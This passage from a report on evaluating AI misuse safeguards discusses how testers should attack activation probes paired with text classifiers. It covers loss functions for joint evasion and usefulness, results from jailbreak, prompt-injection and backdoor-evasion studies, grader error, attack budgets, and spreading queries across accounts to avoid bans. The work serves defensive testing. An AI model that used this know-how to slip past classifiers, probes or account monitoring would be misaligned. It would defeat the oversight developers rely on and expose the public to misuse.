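Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which gives an attacker influence over the activations that the probe reads as well as over the text. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of training a model to evade a probe. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.97 or above in all three (0.5 is chance).

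The result is encouraging but narrow. None of the three attempts targeted a probe and a text classifier scored together. Sel and colleagues also do not describe any of them as optimising against the probe's score, so an attacker who could see that score might do better. They tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign examples. One false alarm among the benign examples is a rate of 1%, ten times the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors, so the test cannot show how many attacks the probe would catch at a production threshold. Sel and colleagues list false positives and adversarial robustness as open questions.

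Reports also need to say what happens to an account that keeps triggering flags. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that an automated attack could beat deployed text classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI while learning only whether each query was flagged. But they used accounts exempt from bans, and the method took months to develop. They expect that the many flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. Their finding therefore applies to the classifiers without the further defence of monitoring accounts for repeated flags. They attacked Anthropic's system as of November 27, 2025, a few days before the company began its shadow deployment of the version with a probe, so the result probably does not cover a probe and text classifier used together.

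A test on accounts that can be banned measures the detectors and the enforcement together. This is useful, as is measuring the detectors alone, but if a report doesn't state which was measured, readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects good detectors or quick bans. An attacker who can open new accounts freely would lose little from a ban.

The last condition is whether the testers knew there was a probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) gives some idea of how much this knowledge can help an attacker. On a Llama model, a probe caught every attack from two general evasion strategies. When the attacker instead picked whichever of 21 candidates the probe scored lowest, the probe caught 65% and attacks succeeded 30% of the time. That attacker could use the probe's scores as well as knowing it existed, so the drop in detection is a rough upper bound on the effect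 of the knowledge alone. On a Mistral model, the probe, built for one specific kind of attack, caught none of the adaptive variants, so knowing about it could not have lowered detection further.

Participants in the red-teaming of Anthropic's production system had access to the defended model, sample questions and the rubrics for grading them. Cunningham and colleagues do not state whether anyone told the participants that a probe was part of the defence. They have since published the design, including the formula for the final score. Attackers can now read it, so they may know more about the system than the participants did.

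*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. It recommends that testers have at least as much access and information as the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. If a developer plans to describe its safeguards at launch, the testers should have that description beforehand.

### Whether testers should get more than attackers have

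Many researchers want to give testers more knowledge and access than any likely attacker would have, partly because secrets leak. Companies publish their designs, staff move between employers, and attackers share what they learn. A test that assumes secrecy stops being valid once the secret gets out, and the developer may not know when that happens.

The other main reason is that testers have less time than attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Attackers have as long as the model stays in service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the red team extra advantages because a bad actor might put in much more effort.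 Testers could have full knowledge of the safeguards, or the developer could loosen the thresholds to make the system easier to attack.

A tester who loosens a threshold in a system with two detectors has to say which threshold moved. Making the probe escalate less often helps attackers who try to avoid the text classifier, while raising the final blocking threshold helps those who face both detectors. The attackers' success rate at a loosened threshold is also not an estimate of their success rate at the real one.

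*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known statement of the broader argument that querying a system from outside is not enough. Charnock and colleagues add that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries.

Developers' experience supports this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), direct access to classifier scores, details of the architecture, prototypes of safeguards before launch, and versions of the model with no protection. Anthropic reports that this access led to more sophisticated discoveries, including a universal jailbreak that made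 the company restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave British testers similar access. UK AISI says both companies provided the non-public tools and safeguard details that its evaluations needed.

None of these accounts includes a comparison group. The government testers were also unusually skilled and worked with the companies for months, so nobody can tell how much of what they found was due to their access. Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade of two text classifiers, but that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Here too, the paper does not separate how much of the experts' success came from skill, tools, time or inside information.

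Deeper access also creates risks. A tester who can query a safety classifier directly learns its weak points, and a leak of the tester's findings would help real attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording what they do. Developers can also withhold access altogether. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested earlier models in depth. AISI may still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before launch.

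The main objection to white-box testing is that it measures a threat nobody faces. Someone with an ordinary account cannot compute gradients through a private model's probe. A developer who hardens the probe against that attack may neglect a cruder one that outsiders can carry out, and the public may see a headline figure from a white-box test and conclude that a sound system is broken. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, argues for testing from outside because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

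Tests that limit the auditor to a real attacker's access give faithful results for the inputs the auditor tried. But an adaptive attacker may find inputs the auditor did not think of, and extra access helps the auditor find more of these in the time available. White-box tests are therefore worth running even though real attackers may lack that access, but their results should not be presented as forecasts of real attacks.

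The practical answer is to run both tests and label each one. One team attacks as an outsider and sees the flags, refusals and delays that a customer would see. Another has the scores, or the weights if the developer allows it. Both teams use the same harmful goals, thresholds and grader, with budgets as close as the methods permit. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between STACK's 71% and 33%, where several things changed at once.

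Suppose outsiders achieve 2 of 100 goals and insiders achieve 40. The probe and classifier then protect the model largely through secrecy, and the developer should plan for someone copying the probe or publishing the thresholds. If insiders also achieve only 2, the protection probably does not depend on secrecy, at least against the searches they ran. If insiders do clearly worse than outsiders, they searched poorly, because they could have ignored their extra information and done what the outsiders did.

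## Scoring an attack on evasion and usefulness together

A joint bypass needs evasion and a useful answer on the same attempt. A tester searching for one is therefore trying to solve this problem:

maximise usefulness, subject to: peak combined score ≤ blocking threshold

Usefulness is how much harmful help the released answer contains, often measured as a share of what the unguarded model would give. The combined score from the probe and classifier determines whether the system blocks the answer. The score's peak matters because a single flag partway through ends the answer.

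The limit has to match the rule the system uses to combine its detectors. If the system flags an exchange when either detector does, each detector needs its own limit. In a cascade, it makes sense to search separately for attacks that avoid escalation and attacks that are escalated but still go unflagged, then keep the better result, because lowering the text classifier's score achieves nothing on an exchange that never escalates.

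### Sum, worst detector or hard limit

Most search methods need a single number for ranking attempts. The usual choice is a weighted sum. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, attacked probes by minimising

behaviour loss + λ × detection loss

The behaviour loss falls as the model gets closer to giving the harmful answer, and the detection loss falls as the probe's score drops. The constant λ sets how much evasion counts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses almost the same formula, with weights of 1 − λ and λ. If the attack must evade a text classifier as well as a probe, the sum gains a third term.

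A tester could instead penalise an attack only for the detector score that is highest relative to its threshold. Another option is to discard every blocked attempt and rank the rest by usefulness.

The table compares these scores on three invented attempts against a system that flags an attempt if either detector does, with both thresholds at zero. Usefulness runs from 0 to 1. The sum score is usefulness minus 0.1 times the total of the two logits, and the worst-detector score is usefulness minus 0.1 times the higher logit. Higher scores are better for the attacker.

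| Attempt | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Usefulness | Sum | Worst detector | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Blocked |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks A first, although the text classifier blocks it. A's very low probe logit outweighs its positive classifier logit. A search guided by this sum may keep lowering the probe's score while the classifier blocks every attempt, and the tester may conclude that the pair is robust.

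The worst-detector score correctly ranks B first only if the weight is suitable. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1, C wins by 1.3 to 1.1, even though its answer is nearly useless. The tester can prevent this by giving no extra credit for scores below the threshold. Even then, A ranks above B if the weight is too low. At a weight of 0.04, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.70.

A hard limit avoids both mistakes, but it gives the search no direction. Early on, the system may block every attempt, and a hard limit scores a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt. A sensible compromise is to steer the search with a penalty and count successes with the hard limit.

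The right penalty also depends on the system. Under Anthropic's weighted average, with an illustrative threshold of zero, attempt A would get through, because 0.55(−6) + 0.45(2) = −2.4. The penalty for that system should be a weighted sum that uses the system's own weights. For example, an attempt with a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −2.3 has a plain average of −0.15, which is below the threshold, but the production weights give 0.065, so the system would block it.

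The usefulness term is often only a rough proxy for how useful the answer is. The attack in *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, for example, maximises the probability that the model opens with a fixed phrase of agreement. That probability is quick to compute at every step, but a model may agree and then say nothing of value, so someone still has to grade the finished answers.

### One detector at a time, or both at once

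Attacking the detectors in turn, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their staged attack, is easier to organise than attacking both at once, but a change that evades one detector can interfere with a change that evades the other. Both detectors respond to the whole exchange, so wording added to lower the text classifier's score also changes the activations and may raise the probe's score again. Extra wording can also reduce usefulness. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 jailbreaks and found that those adding more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce the model's accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

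An attack on both detectors at once scores every candidate against the whole system, so any interference shows up during the attack. Bayoumi and colleagues set up their adaptive test this way. Their defence changes the incoming prompt and checks the outgoing answer. The attacking model received only what the full defence released, so it had to find prompts that worked against both steps together.

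*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by optimising against two probes at once. The probes detect attempts to extract hidden text, such as a chatbot's confidential instructions. Each one appends a fixed sentence to the prompt and uses the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence's tokens. When the attacker optimised against one probe, 0.7% of attacks got past both. Optimising against both raised this to 5.9%, but the share of attacks that made the model leak the hidden text, whether or not a probe caught them, fell from 29.9% to 24.0%.

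A tester who had run only the single-probe attack would have underestimated the risk about eightfold. The drop in leaks also shows that evading a second detector made the attack less useful to the attacker. But the two probes were of the same type and used token probabilities instead of activations. An activation probe and a text classifier have less in common, so evading both could reduce the attack's usefulness more.

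Researchers studying image classifiers met the same problem years earlier. Attackers made small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabelled it, and some defences added a detector for altered pictures. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten such detectors by writing new loss functions that took the detector into account. Warren He and colleagues showed that year that combining several weak defences did not make a strong one, because an adaptive attacker could still beat the combination with small changes to the image. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests, and argued that each defence should be tested with an attack designed for it.

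Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues explained in 2021 why some combined attacks fail. An attack with two goals often overshoots on one at the expense of the other, much like attempt A, which ranks first by the sum in the table. The researchers adjusted each step so that progress on one goal would not undo progress on the other, and defeated four detectors that had seemed strong. Image attacks have an advantage, though, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while text changes a whole token at a time. This history shows that weak testing can make a detector seem strong, but it does not predict how often attacks on language models will succeed.

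### What attacks on language-model probes have found

Bailey and colleagues showed early on that a language model can produce harmful answers while its activations look harmless. Their probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks while flagging 1% of benign examples. Attacks that also minimised the probe's score often cut detection from 100% to 0%, and the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time.

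The most successful attacks inserted optimised numbers, instead of words, directly into the model's input layer, which nobody can do through an ordinary account. Attacks using real text fooled the probes only partly, even with access to the model's output probabilities and the probe's score. The researchers could not find a text attack that worked across requests, so they had to build a new one for each. A probe whose weights and scores are private should be even harder to beat with text.

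Bailey and colleagues alternated between attacking a probe and retraining it on the successful attacks. After more than 70 rounds, the attacker could still find new activations that evaded the probe. A model can seemingly represent a harmful task in many ways, so a probe trained on known attacks may always miss some of them. The researchers did not pair the probe with a text classifier, so their results don't show whether the same attacks would have looked suspicious as text.

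They also measured both goals, reporting a jailbreak rate and a detection rate for each attack. When a probe catches nothing, those two rates are enough, because every successful jailbreak gets past it. When it catches only some attempts, a report should also give the number that both draw a harmful answer and evade the probe. If an attack draws harmful answers on 60% of attempts and the probe misses 50% of them all, the share that do both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

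*BASIS* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that uses two probes on the model's attention patterns. One estimates whether an injection is present, and the other whether it will succeed. Against a mix of fixed attacks, the second probe caught 94.0% of the injections that would have succeeded, and 0.6% of attacks beat the full defence. An attacker with full access then optimised injections both to succeed and to lower the second probe's score. Detection fell to 73.3%, and 24.0% of attacks beat the defence.

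Weaker detection explains only part of that fortyfold rise. The share of successful injections that the probe missed rose about 4.5-fold, from 6.0% to 26.7%. The rest presumably came from the model obeying the optimised injections much more often than the fixed ones. A search that improves both evasion and usefulness can therefore do far more damage than the drop in detection alone would cause.

The adaptive results given earlier from Subhadip Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* no longer count as evidence. In November 2026, Mitra added a note explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. These include the 65% detection rate on Llama, the 30% attack success rate and the Mistral result. Any estimate based on them of how much knowing about a probe helps an attacker is also unsupported. Mitra also argues that a defence which checks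 whether activations at one layer look benign cannot stop an attack that makes them look benign there. This theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments, but it leaves open how hard such an attack is to find.

### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A low success rate may mean that the detectors are good or that the search was poor. The runs against the unguarded model and against each detector alone help to show which. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each target, both defended and undefended. It jailbroke all five undefended models almost every time, but its success fell to near zero on three of the five defended versions. Because the attacker could break the undefended models, its failures against the defended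 ones are evidence that the defence worked. That defence was extra training, with no detector, but the same reasoning applies to a probe and a text classifier.

In a cascade, testing the text classifier alone means sending it every exchange. Across the runs on a pair of detectors, several patterns are possible:

- If the search fails even against the unguarded model, it shows nothing about the detectors.
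- If it beats the unguarded model but neither detector alone, each detector resists that search by itself.
- If it beats each detector alone but not the pair, either the pairing really helps or the search handles two goals badly.

In the last case, the recorded scores may show the attempts alternating between beating the probe while the classifier blocks and beating the classifier while the probe blocks. This is the overshooting that Bryniarski and colleagues found, and the tester should try a different objective before crediting the two defences with stopping the attack. If both scores instead fall together and the answers become useless, the defence may be forcing a real trade-off between evasion and usefulness.

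Attack success should also rise with effort, as GPT-5's did against the probe that Blandfort and Graham tested. A weaker attacker in the same test made no progress, so the probe would have looked excellent if they had used only that attacker. If success stays low and flat as effort increases, the search may not be using its feedback effectively. If success is still climbing at the end, a larger budget would probably find more successful attacks.

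Finally, the attack has to target the detector that the system runs. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) gives an example from a different problem, the search for hidden backdoors. The backdoor makes a model ignore any text between certain markers. One detection method divides the model's attention to the marked text by its attention to a nearby stretch of equal length. The ratio was 1.97 in the normal model and 0.42 in a backdoored one.

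Russinovich first trained a backdoor to match the normal amount of attention to the marked text, and the training met that target almost exactly. But attention to the nearby text also changed, and the ratio between the two rose to 7.31, which made the model even easier to detect. The attack had optimised a stand-in for the detector, so a tester who stopped there would have overrated the detector.

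Russinovich then trained against the ratio, which brought it down to 1.20, within the normal range. But the model stopped ignoring the marked text and could retrieve 97% of the facts hidden there. Judged by evasion alone, the attack succeeded, but the resulting model was almost ordinary and no longer did what the attacker wanted. A second model kept part of the backdoor. Russinovich leaves open whether a better attack could achieve both evasion and usefulness.

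The scores a tester uses to search for attacks on a probe and text classifier can differ from the live system's in many ways. The tester's copy of the probe may come from an older version of the model, or the search may use the average score over an answer when the system acts on the highest score. Rerunning the best attempts on the live system with its current thresholds would expose these errors.

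### How graders judge usefulness

Evasion is simple to record because the system either blocks an attempt or doesn't. Usefulness requires judgement, and testers cannot check dangerous instructions by following them. Most large tests use rubric grading, in which a language model checks an answer against a list of harmful details.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built such a list for *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's report on how well commercial models resist jailbreaks. They collected ten answers to each harmful question from an open model whose safety training they had bypassed. They discarded the unhelpful answers, had the model extract the key details from the rest, and merged these into one rubric. The rubric marks which details would help someone cause harm, and only those count.

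Three automated graders then score each answer from 0 to 1. The first rates how fully the answer complies, the second rates how relevant it is to the question, and the third measures the share of the harmful details in a rubric that the answer contains. An attempt succeeds if its answer scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a 50% threshold, but they count an answer as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many rubric items as the unguarded model's answer does. If a rubric has 20 items and the unguarded model's answer satisfies 12, an answer that satisfies seven meets their threshold of six but not Timm and colleagues' threshold of ten. Shah and colleagues also use 0.5, as a cut-off on the overall score that StrongREJECT, a trained grader, gives each answer. Using one half in all three cases does not make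 the success rates comparable.

The threshold of half the details is also arbitrary. An answer could contain half of them but lack the one step that makes the rest work, or contain fewer and still supply exactly what the attacker was missing. A rubric also doesn't establish that the details are correct. Timm and colleagues say they do not directly assess accuracy, and their human labellers, who were red-teamers and not subject experts, decided only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check.

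Those labellers judged 600 answers, and the automated judge agreed with them on 89.0%. It missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to about a third for biology.

The 23.6% figure may understate the rate in ordinary use. For the two models that were easier to jailbreak, Timm and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had classed as successes and as failures. In most tests, far more answers are classed as failures, and these include the jailbreaks the judge missed. They also re-examined only the cases where the judge and the labeller disagreed, which can raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

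The judge's misses have a large effect when a study sets a high bar for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the questions in a domain. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every question would score only about 76%. In biology it would score about 67% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have found more jailbreaks than they report.

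False credits matter more in a long search, because the error rate per answer understates the error rate per goal when each goal gets many answers. Bayoumi and colleagues allow up to ten tries per goal and stop at the first one that their judge scores as a success. If a judge wrongly credited 2.3% of failures and its errors were independent, an attacker that never succeeded would still be credited on about 21% of goals. The real figure would probably be lower, because many failed attempts are plain refusals, which a judge rarely scores as successes.

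The attacker can also end up optimising against the judge. In Bayoumi and colleagues' test, the classifier that scored the final results also gave the attacker a verdict after each try. This keeps the fixed and adaptive results comparable. The search stopped at the first success, so the only feedback the attacker could use was that earlier tries had failed. With detailed scores, an attacker could find and exploit the judge's errors. Using a different judge for the final count would reduce this risk. Against a strong system there should be few apparent joint bypasses, so people can read all of them, along with a sample of the failures to estimate how many bypasses the judge missed.

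### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack may get past the detectors but make the model less capable. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. They usually measure it by comparing the model's accuracy on harmless exam questions, which have known answers, with and without the jailbreak.

Early results were encouraging for defenders because the attacks made the model much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a request into pieces and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned that the wide gap between the two attacks meant attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

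In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues showed that such attacks exist. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks and found that stronger models lose less accuracy. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Davies and colleagues had published, performed best. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it evaded detection on 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

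These findings concern different models and different kinds of attack, so they don't conflict. Ciphers and split requests make the model do extra work before it can answer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking puts a string in front of the question and leaves the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the string misleads the classifier while the model ignores it. Across 135 such strings, they found no link between how much a string lowered the classifier's score and how much it reduced the model's accuracy, although only six of the strings brought the score below 0.7.

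A percentage loss can also make an attack seem less useful than it is. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting scored 87.3% on GPQA Diamond when averaged over all the jailbreaks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.2% with no jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks the newest model may therefore get better help than an older model could give with no safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues scored each exchange with what they call the latest deployed Constitutional Classifier, which they identify as an exchange classifier. They don't mention a probe, so the 92% to 100% result is evidence only about the text classifier. That result comes from 25 harmful biology prompts, and 92% means 23 of them. Because they measured the accuracy loss on other, harmless questions, they did not count how many attempts both evaded the classifier and produced a useful answer.

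A probe may help against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because if the model ignores the added string and understands the question as usual, its activations may look as suspicious as they would without the string. But Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker can reshape activations and still get harmful answers. On a harder task, when they hid the writing of database queries from probes, the model still wrote the queries but got them wrong more often. Nobody has published a run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the combined score of a probe and a text classifier with graded answers, which would show whether adding a probe helps against that attack.

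Jailbreaks may also reduce capability more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without safety refusals carry out biology research tasks with tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much more damage than it had on exam questions. They think the added text distracted the agent from its instructions, which an attacker could probably fix by optimising for that setting. They advise developers not to rely on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe.

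## Budgets of queries, compute, time and money

If an attack can evade the detectors without making the model much less capable, most of the attacker's effort goes into finding it. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort produced it, and which system looks stronger can depend on whether that effort is measured in queries, compute, time or money.

### Units of effort

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
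|---|---|---|
| Queries | How many chances the attacker had to learn from the system | Work done offline between queries |
| Flagged queries | How visible the attacker was to the developer | Unflagged and offline work |
| Compute, in arithmetic operations or GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour) | How much hardware the search needed | Human skill and limits on accounts |
| Expert hours | How much skilled attention the attack needed | Programs that run unattended |
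| Dollars | What the attacker paid | Skill that money cannot quickly buy |

Queries, compute, time and money do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack developed by Davies and colleagues, took about $330 and 660,000 queries against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against GPT-5's input classifier, it took about $210 and 800,000 queries, which is 36% less money for 21% more queries. At the Anthropic rate per query, the GPT-5 attack would have cost $400, almost twice the real figure. Dollar figures, which FAR.AI's leaderboard also estimates, therefore depend on each developer's prices as well as its defences.

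A single query can also involve a lot of uncounted computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that each had up to ten queries per harmful goal. One uses gradients and tests 128 candidate changes on the model before each counted query. Running it on 200 goals took 3 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 for each of the other two attacks.

Even hours can be measured in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues estimated red-teamers' total time from usage logs, in five-minute blocks, but relied on the red-teamers' own reports for how long each jailbreak took to develop.

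Automation is also changing how much compute it takes to replace an hour of expert work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of building a red-teaming method, probably a heavily automated one, that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic announced on October 19, 2026 that it had met this goal, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. A test that measured resistance only in human hours may therefore be a poor guide to resistance against an attacker with a good automated system.

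### Curves instead of single rates

Plotting the attack success rate against budget, rather than reporting it at a single budget, shows how often attacks succeed at smaller budgets and whether more effort would probably have found more of them.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for two automated attackers in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They gave both attackers the same 100 randomly chosen harmful cyber objectives to pursue against Beam, a language model developed by their employer, Reflection AI. One attacker, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt based on the target's reply. The other is an agent that can also hold long conversations, return to an earlier point in a session and, in some settings, change the output Beam receives from its tools.

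| | Agentic attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries allowed per objective when half were broken | 30 | 131 |
| Objectives broken with 256 queries allowed | 84% | 54% |

The query figures are limits for each objective, not averages. An objective that an attacker broke on its third query used only three.

PAIR's curve had almost flattened. When its limit rose from 131 queries to 256, it broke only about four more objectives. The agentic attacker's result shows that the curve flattened because of PAIR's own limits. A developer who had seen only PAIR's curve might have wrongly concluded that Beam could withstand attacks on nearly half the objectives however long an attacker tried. Choosing a better attacker mattered more than allowing more queries, since the agent broke almost as many objectives with 30 queries each as PAIR did with 256.

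Both attackers used the same language model, and the same judge scored them, so the gap comes from how they searched and what they could change. The comparison may have disadvantaged PAIR, which was introduced as a way to find jailbreaks in about twenty queries but ran here as one chain of up to 256 rewrites. Counting only queries to Beam also leaves out the compute each attacker used to choose its next move.

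These figures do not measure a probe and a text classifier together. Alfano and colleagues say the target's defences were fixed but specify only one, a standing set of instructions for a coding agent. They describe no probe or text classifier blocking the attempts, and they tested their own probe separately, on recorded attacks. An objective counted as broken when the judge decided that a response violated the company's cyber policy, a looser standard than grading usefulness against a rubric.

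### Measuring effort in compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose putting compute on the horizontal axis instead of queries. They estimate the arithmetic operations for every part of an attack, including the target model's replies, any gradients, the attacking model and the judge. The cost of processing text once is roughly

operations ≈ 2 × number of model parameters × number of tokens

They then plot the share of goals broken against the average compute used per goal. One summary of this curve is the compute at which the attack first breaks half the goals, which they treat as infinite if it never does. Another, average efficiency, describes the attacker's success per unit of compute.

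Their results show that attacks with the same success rate can need very different amounts of compute. On a base model with no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten queries. But to succeed on half the goals, the gradient attack needed 59.3 trillion operations per goal, compared with 9.2 trillion for an attack that picks from ready-made templates, so an attacker would have no reason to use the gradient attack against that model.

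Curves of attack success against compute can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a version of it with extra safety training. PAIR succeeded more often against the version with extra training when it had little compute, but more often against the original when it had more. Tests at two different budgets could therefore have disagreed about which model was safer.

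An attack uses more compute on a larger model even when it does the same amount of searching. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute to break half the goals on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than from extra searching. The templates needed only 2.8 times as much compute and still broke 94% of goals on the larger model.

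The study covers open models of up to 8 billion parameters, allows at most ten queries per goal and includes no attacks adapted to a defence. Compute is also an awkward measure of an outsider's effort against a system like Anthropic's, because the developer runs the model, the probe and the text classifier, while the outsider pays per query and risks a ban. Compute is more useful for comparing searches that a tester runs on a local copy of the system.

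### The cost of inventing an attack and of reusing it

An attacker pays once to invent a method, again to run it against each new system, and then a little for every harmful question:

total cost = invention + (runs × cost per run) + (questions × cost per question)

The $330 for Boundary Point Jailbreaking covers one run and excludes the months spent developing the method. According to UK AISI's summary for general readers, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method even with the institute's help. The $330 also excludes the work of getting past the model's own refusals, for which Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that people had already found.

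An attacker can spread the cost of one run, about $330, over every question they ask afterwards, which comes to $33 each for ten questions or 33 cents each for a thousand. When Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran the attack against the company's deployed classifiers, one run produced 135 strings that they could reuse on new questions, so blocking a single known string would have left the attacker with many others.

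Reusing an attack on new questions still takes some effort. On harmful biology questions that the attack had not trained on, the answers Davies and colleagues got from Sonnet 4.5 earned 25.5% of the rubric score on average. Taking the best of 50 attempts per question raised this to 39.9%. With basic follow-up prompting, the average was 68% and the best score within 50 queries was 80.4%. The averages exclude attempts that produced no answer, so the average across all queries was lower.

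Whether the months needed to invent an attack protect anyone depends on who has to do that work. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who might never develop such a method. But one skilled group could develop it and share the strings or the software, which others would only have to reuse. Davies and colleagues withheld their code, their strings and some details of the method for this reason. A developer can also make old strings less useful by retraining its classifiers, which would force attackers to run the attack again. A report should separately state the resources needed to invent an attack, to run it and to reuse its results, and say which of these a typical attacker would need.

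### Did the tested system include a probe?

Davies and colleagues probably did not face a probe when they attacked Sonnet 4.5's classifiers. Their attack came a few days before Anthropic began its shadow deployment of the system with a probe, and a shadow deployment does not block anything. They also describe their target as based on language models and cite the paper on Anthropic's first-generation system, which had no probe.

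The other evidence comes from Anthropic, which reproduced the attack and reported in a preliminary analysis that probe-based classifiers may resist it better than text classifiers do. That comparison would make little sense if the attack had already beaten a probe. The analysis is a reason to test the combined system, but it can't replace that test because Anthropic gave no figures.

For GPT-5, the target on November 6 and 7 was only the input classifier, which Davies and colleagues do not describe as reading activations. Neither cost is therefore an estimate of what it would take to beat a probe and a text classifier together.

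With a probe added, the attacker could still learn whether the system flagged each query, but might need more queries to find useful changes. Anthropic's preliminary analysis also suggests that switching randomly between two similarly trained classifiers may help, even when the attack can beat each one separately. Davies and colleagues did not test systems whose answers vary much at random.

### Flags, bans and account monitoring

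Davies and colleagues ran their attack on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the search would raise many flags, and the developer could respond long before it finished. An attacker would therefore also have to beat account monitoring.

Banning accounts could greatly increase an attacker's costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system flags half of 660,000 queries and the developer bans an account at its twentieth flag. The attacker would use up 16,500 accounts. If each account cost a dollar, the accounts would cost 50 times as much as the queries. An ordinary user whose queries are flagged 0.05% of the time would need 40,000 queries on average to reach twenty flags. A chemist whose legitimate questions attract more flags would reach twenty sooner, so a strict rule could ban legitimate users.

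That calculation assumes the developer treats each account separately. An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below the limit, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) identifies this weakness in account-level defences against similar attacks. Batch-level monitoring instead looks for suspicious patterns across many queries and accounts. Davies and colleagues recommend it because defences that judge one exchange at a time struggle to stop their attack. But it is hard to do quickly. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a model by training on its answers, concludes that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after they have happened. Attackers reportedly spread their queries over accounts in different places, which makes related queries hard to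 connect.

In a cascade, the probe escalates some exchanges that the system then allows. The user may never notice these escalations, but the developer can count them. An account that keeps triggering the probe without ever being blocked might be worth investigating. But Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of all traffic, so a few escalations are very weak evidence of an attack.

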